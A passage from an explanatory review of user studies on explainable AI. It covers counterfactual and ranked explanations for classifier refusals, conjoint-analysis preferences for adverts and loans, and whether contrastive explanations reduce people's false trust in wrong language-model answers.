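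Unchanged trust may therefore have been the right response. The explanations came after the errors and did not make the model more accurate. Lucic and colleagues designed them to be used in hindsight, since the program requires the actual sales figures.

Among people who saw the explanations, the university researchers trusted the model more than the company's staff did and were more in favour of using it. Most of the staff, who were closer to the people who would have to work with the forecasts, neither trusted nor distrusted it.

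### Advice after a refusal

Someone refused by a classifier may care less about trusting it than about getting a different answer next time. A counterfactual can help by giving a change that would work, but the person may be unable to make that change. For example, a bank's program may have no data on whether an applicant has children to look after, and so recommend a higher income to someone who can't take on more shifts. Using less of their credit limit might have worked just as well, but the explanation wouldn't mention it.

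*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) reports three experiments on this problem, with about 100 people each. Participants acted as career counsellors for students whose internship applications a classifier had rejected. They were told that the students were short of money and at risk of eviction. Each student had zero to five stars in four skills, and participants could choose up to four courses, each of which added one star. Participants earned a bonus if the new application succeeded, and a larger one if the student could finish the courses sooner.

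In the first experiment, participants saw either a counterfactual or a ranked list of the three most important skills. The counterfactual showed the closest set of skills that the classifier would accept, much like a nearest unlike neighbour. Because of the timetable, following this advice sometimes took three semesters when another choice of courses would have taken two. The second experiment compared the ranked list with bars showing how much each skill counted, and the third compared it with two counterfactuals side by side.

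| Format compared with the ranked list | Success: this format | Success: list | Semesters when the timetable clashed: this format | Semesters when the timetable clashed: list | Preferred this format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% | 77.2% | 2.90 | 2.47 | 74% |
| Bars | 81.0% | 79.2% | 2.62 | 2.52 | 76% |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 72.3% | 2.95 | 2.36 | 75% |

One counterfactual did not significantly improve the success rate, and it led to slower plans when the timetable clashed. Successful plans took two or three semesters, so the average of 2.90 means roughly nine in ten took three, compared with just under half for the ranked list. When the timetable didn't clash, the counterfactual led to slightly faster plans (2.00 semesters against 2.08). Two counterfactuals raised the success rate substantially, but the plans were just as slow.

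Most people followed the counterfactual closely, even when it conflicted with the student's need for speed. With the ranked list, they more often weighed both aims. One participant skipped the most important skill because "Time here was more important". Upadhyay and colleagues connect this with Celar and Byrne (2023), who used the drink-driving task and found that counterfactual explanations helped people make more accurate decisions of their own than causal explanations did. Concentrating on one goal helps when a task has only one, as the drink-driving task did.

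The counterfactuals in the internship task were true, and the suggested courses would have worked, but participants mistook one sufficient change for the only one. About three quarters of them still preferred the counterfactuals. The experiments did not measure trust in the classifier, and the participants were not the people it had refused, who would know more about their own circumstances and might notice bad advice sooner.

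### Preferences for adverts and loans

*Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021) compared the same explanation formats in two settings. The one close to recommendation was a system that picks an advert for someone based on the websites they have visited. The one close to classification was a system that approves or refuses loan applications. The surveys measured which explanations people preferred, not whether they trusted either system.

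Respondents read about a fictional consumer and chose which of two explanations that person would prefer. One was always a counterfactual, such as a list of websites without which an advert would not have appeared, much like the counterfactuals for film recommendations. The other ranked attributes by importance. A one-sided ranking listed only the attributes that counted towards the decision, and a two-sided ranking also listed those that counted against it. The one-sided ranking is the format most similar to a recommender's list of shared attributes.

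The explanations also differed in length and detail, and the researchers used the pattern of choices to estimate how much each feature added to an explanation's appeal. This method is known as conjoint analysis. The chance that an average respondent picks explanation A over B, if they differ only in format, is

e^d ÷ (1 + e^d), where d = score of A's format − score of B's format.

The first survey had 216 respondents, who judged both adverts and refused loans. The second had 960, split between four kinds of loan decision.

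| Decision explained | Counterfactual | One-sided ranking | Two-sided ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advert shown | −0.44 | 0.77 | −0.33 |
| Loan refused (first survey) | 0.13 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| Laptop loan refused | −0.15 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Mortgage refused | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Laptop loan granted | −0.92 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| Mortgage granted | −1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

For adverts, the one-sided ranking scores about 1.20 more than the counterfactual, so an average respondent would pick it about 77% of the time. For refused loans in the first survey, the counterfactual leads by 0.16, so the choice would split 54% to 46%. None of the differences between formats was significant for refused loans in either survey.

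People's preferences for adverts therefore did not fully carry over to loans. The one-sided ranking was the clear favourite for adverts but was never significantly better than the two-sided ranking for loans. The counterfactual was unpopular for adverts but did about as well as the other formats for refusals.

The results for granted loans suggest why. The counterfactual was unpopular there too, even though the system was a classifier, so the outcome seems to matter more than the kind of system. People who have been refused a loan want to know what would have led to approval, but people who have been approved have little use for knowing what would have led to refusal. Ramon and colleagues had predicted this, partly because people tend to prefer information about what happened to information about what didn't. A film suggestion is usually welcome or at least harmless, so people may have little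 use for a contrastive explanation there either.

Respondents also preferred broad categories for adverts ("sports websites") but specific attributes for loans. They generally preferred six attributes to three.

The survey respondents were guessing what a fictional person would want, and none had just been refused a mortgage themselves. The counterfactuals and rankings also differed in presentation as well as logic, since the counterfactuals were sentences with a double negative and the rankings were charts. The surveys did not test whether the preferred format would make anyone accept a decision or trust a system more.

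### Whether contrast helps people reject wrong answers

The evidence is mixed on whether contrastive explanations help people notice a system's errors. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues (2021) on an app that gave advice about insulin doses. Compared with people who saw no explanation, people who saw contrastive rules felt they understood the app better but were no better at predicting its advice, and they tended to follow the advice even when it was wrong.

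Lee and Chew had a more encouraging result. According to Upadhyay and colleagues, both clinicians and laypeople in that study accepted fewer wrong assessments of a patient's physical condition with counterfactuals than with attribute-based explanations. But in a study by Yacoby and colleagues, judges assessing defendants before trial first misread the counterfactuals and then ignored them.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested a different kind of contrast on answers from a language model. The participants were high-school graduates, and the questions were science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, chosen to be so difficult that few people could check the answers themselves. Each participant judged whether each of eight answers was right. Four of the answers were wrong, and correct judgements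 earned a small bonus. One group of 25 people saw only the answers, and four other groups of 25 each saw them with a different kind of explanation. One kind gave reasons for the answer, and another gave reasons both for and against it.

The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If someone accepts 68 of 100 right answers and 47 of 100 wrong ones, false trust is 47 ÷ (68 + 47), or 41%.

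| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasons for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |

Explanations that gave reasons for and against the answer led to the lowest false trust (the share of accepted answers that were wrong), but it was still two in five. Explanations that gave only reasons for the answer made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Palod and colleagues write that these one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with showing the answer alone, but their figures show that it fell from 47.3% to 43.9%, while the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose.

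The advantage of the two-sided explanations could also be due to chance. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, and the drop from 58.0% to 46.9% has a p-value of about .12 even if every judgement counts as independent. The researchers didn't report significance tests for these comparisons. Overall accuracy with reasons for and against was 60.4%, the same as with the model's written reasoning.

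Participants called the two-sided explanations helpful 72.4% of the time, compared with 83.0% for explanations that gave only reasons in favour. But the reasons against may be what helps people catch errors.

This task resembles judging a classifier's output because participants had to accept or reject answers that were either right or wrong. But a language model's answer isn't one of two fixed labels, so an argument against one answer to a physics problem may leave the right answer unknown.

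The reasons for and against also came from a different language model than the answers, so they could help someone check an answer but not find out how the answering model had reached it.
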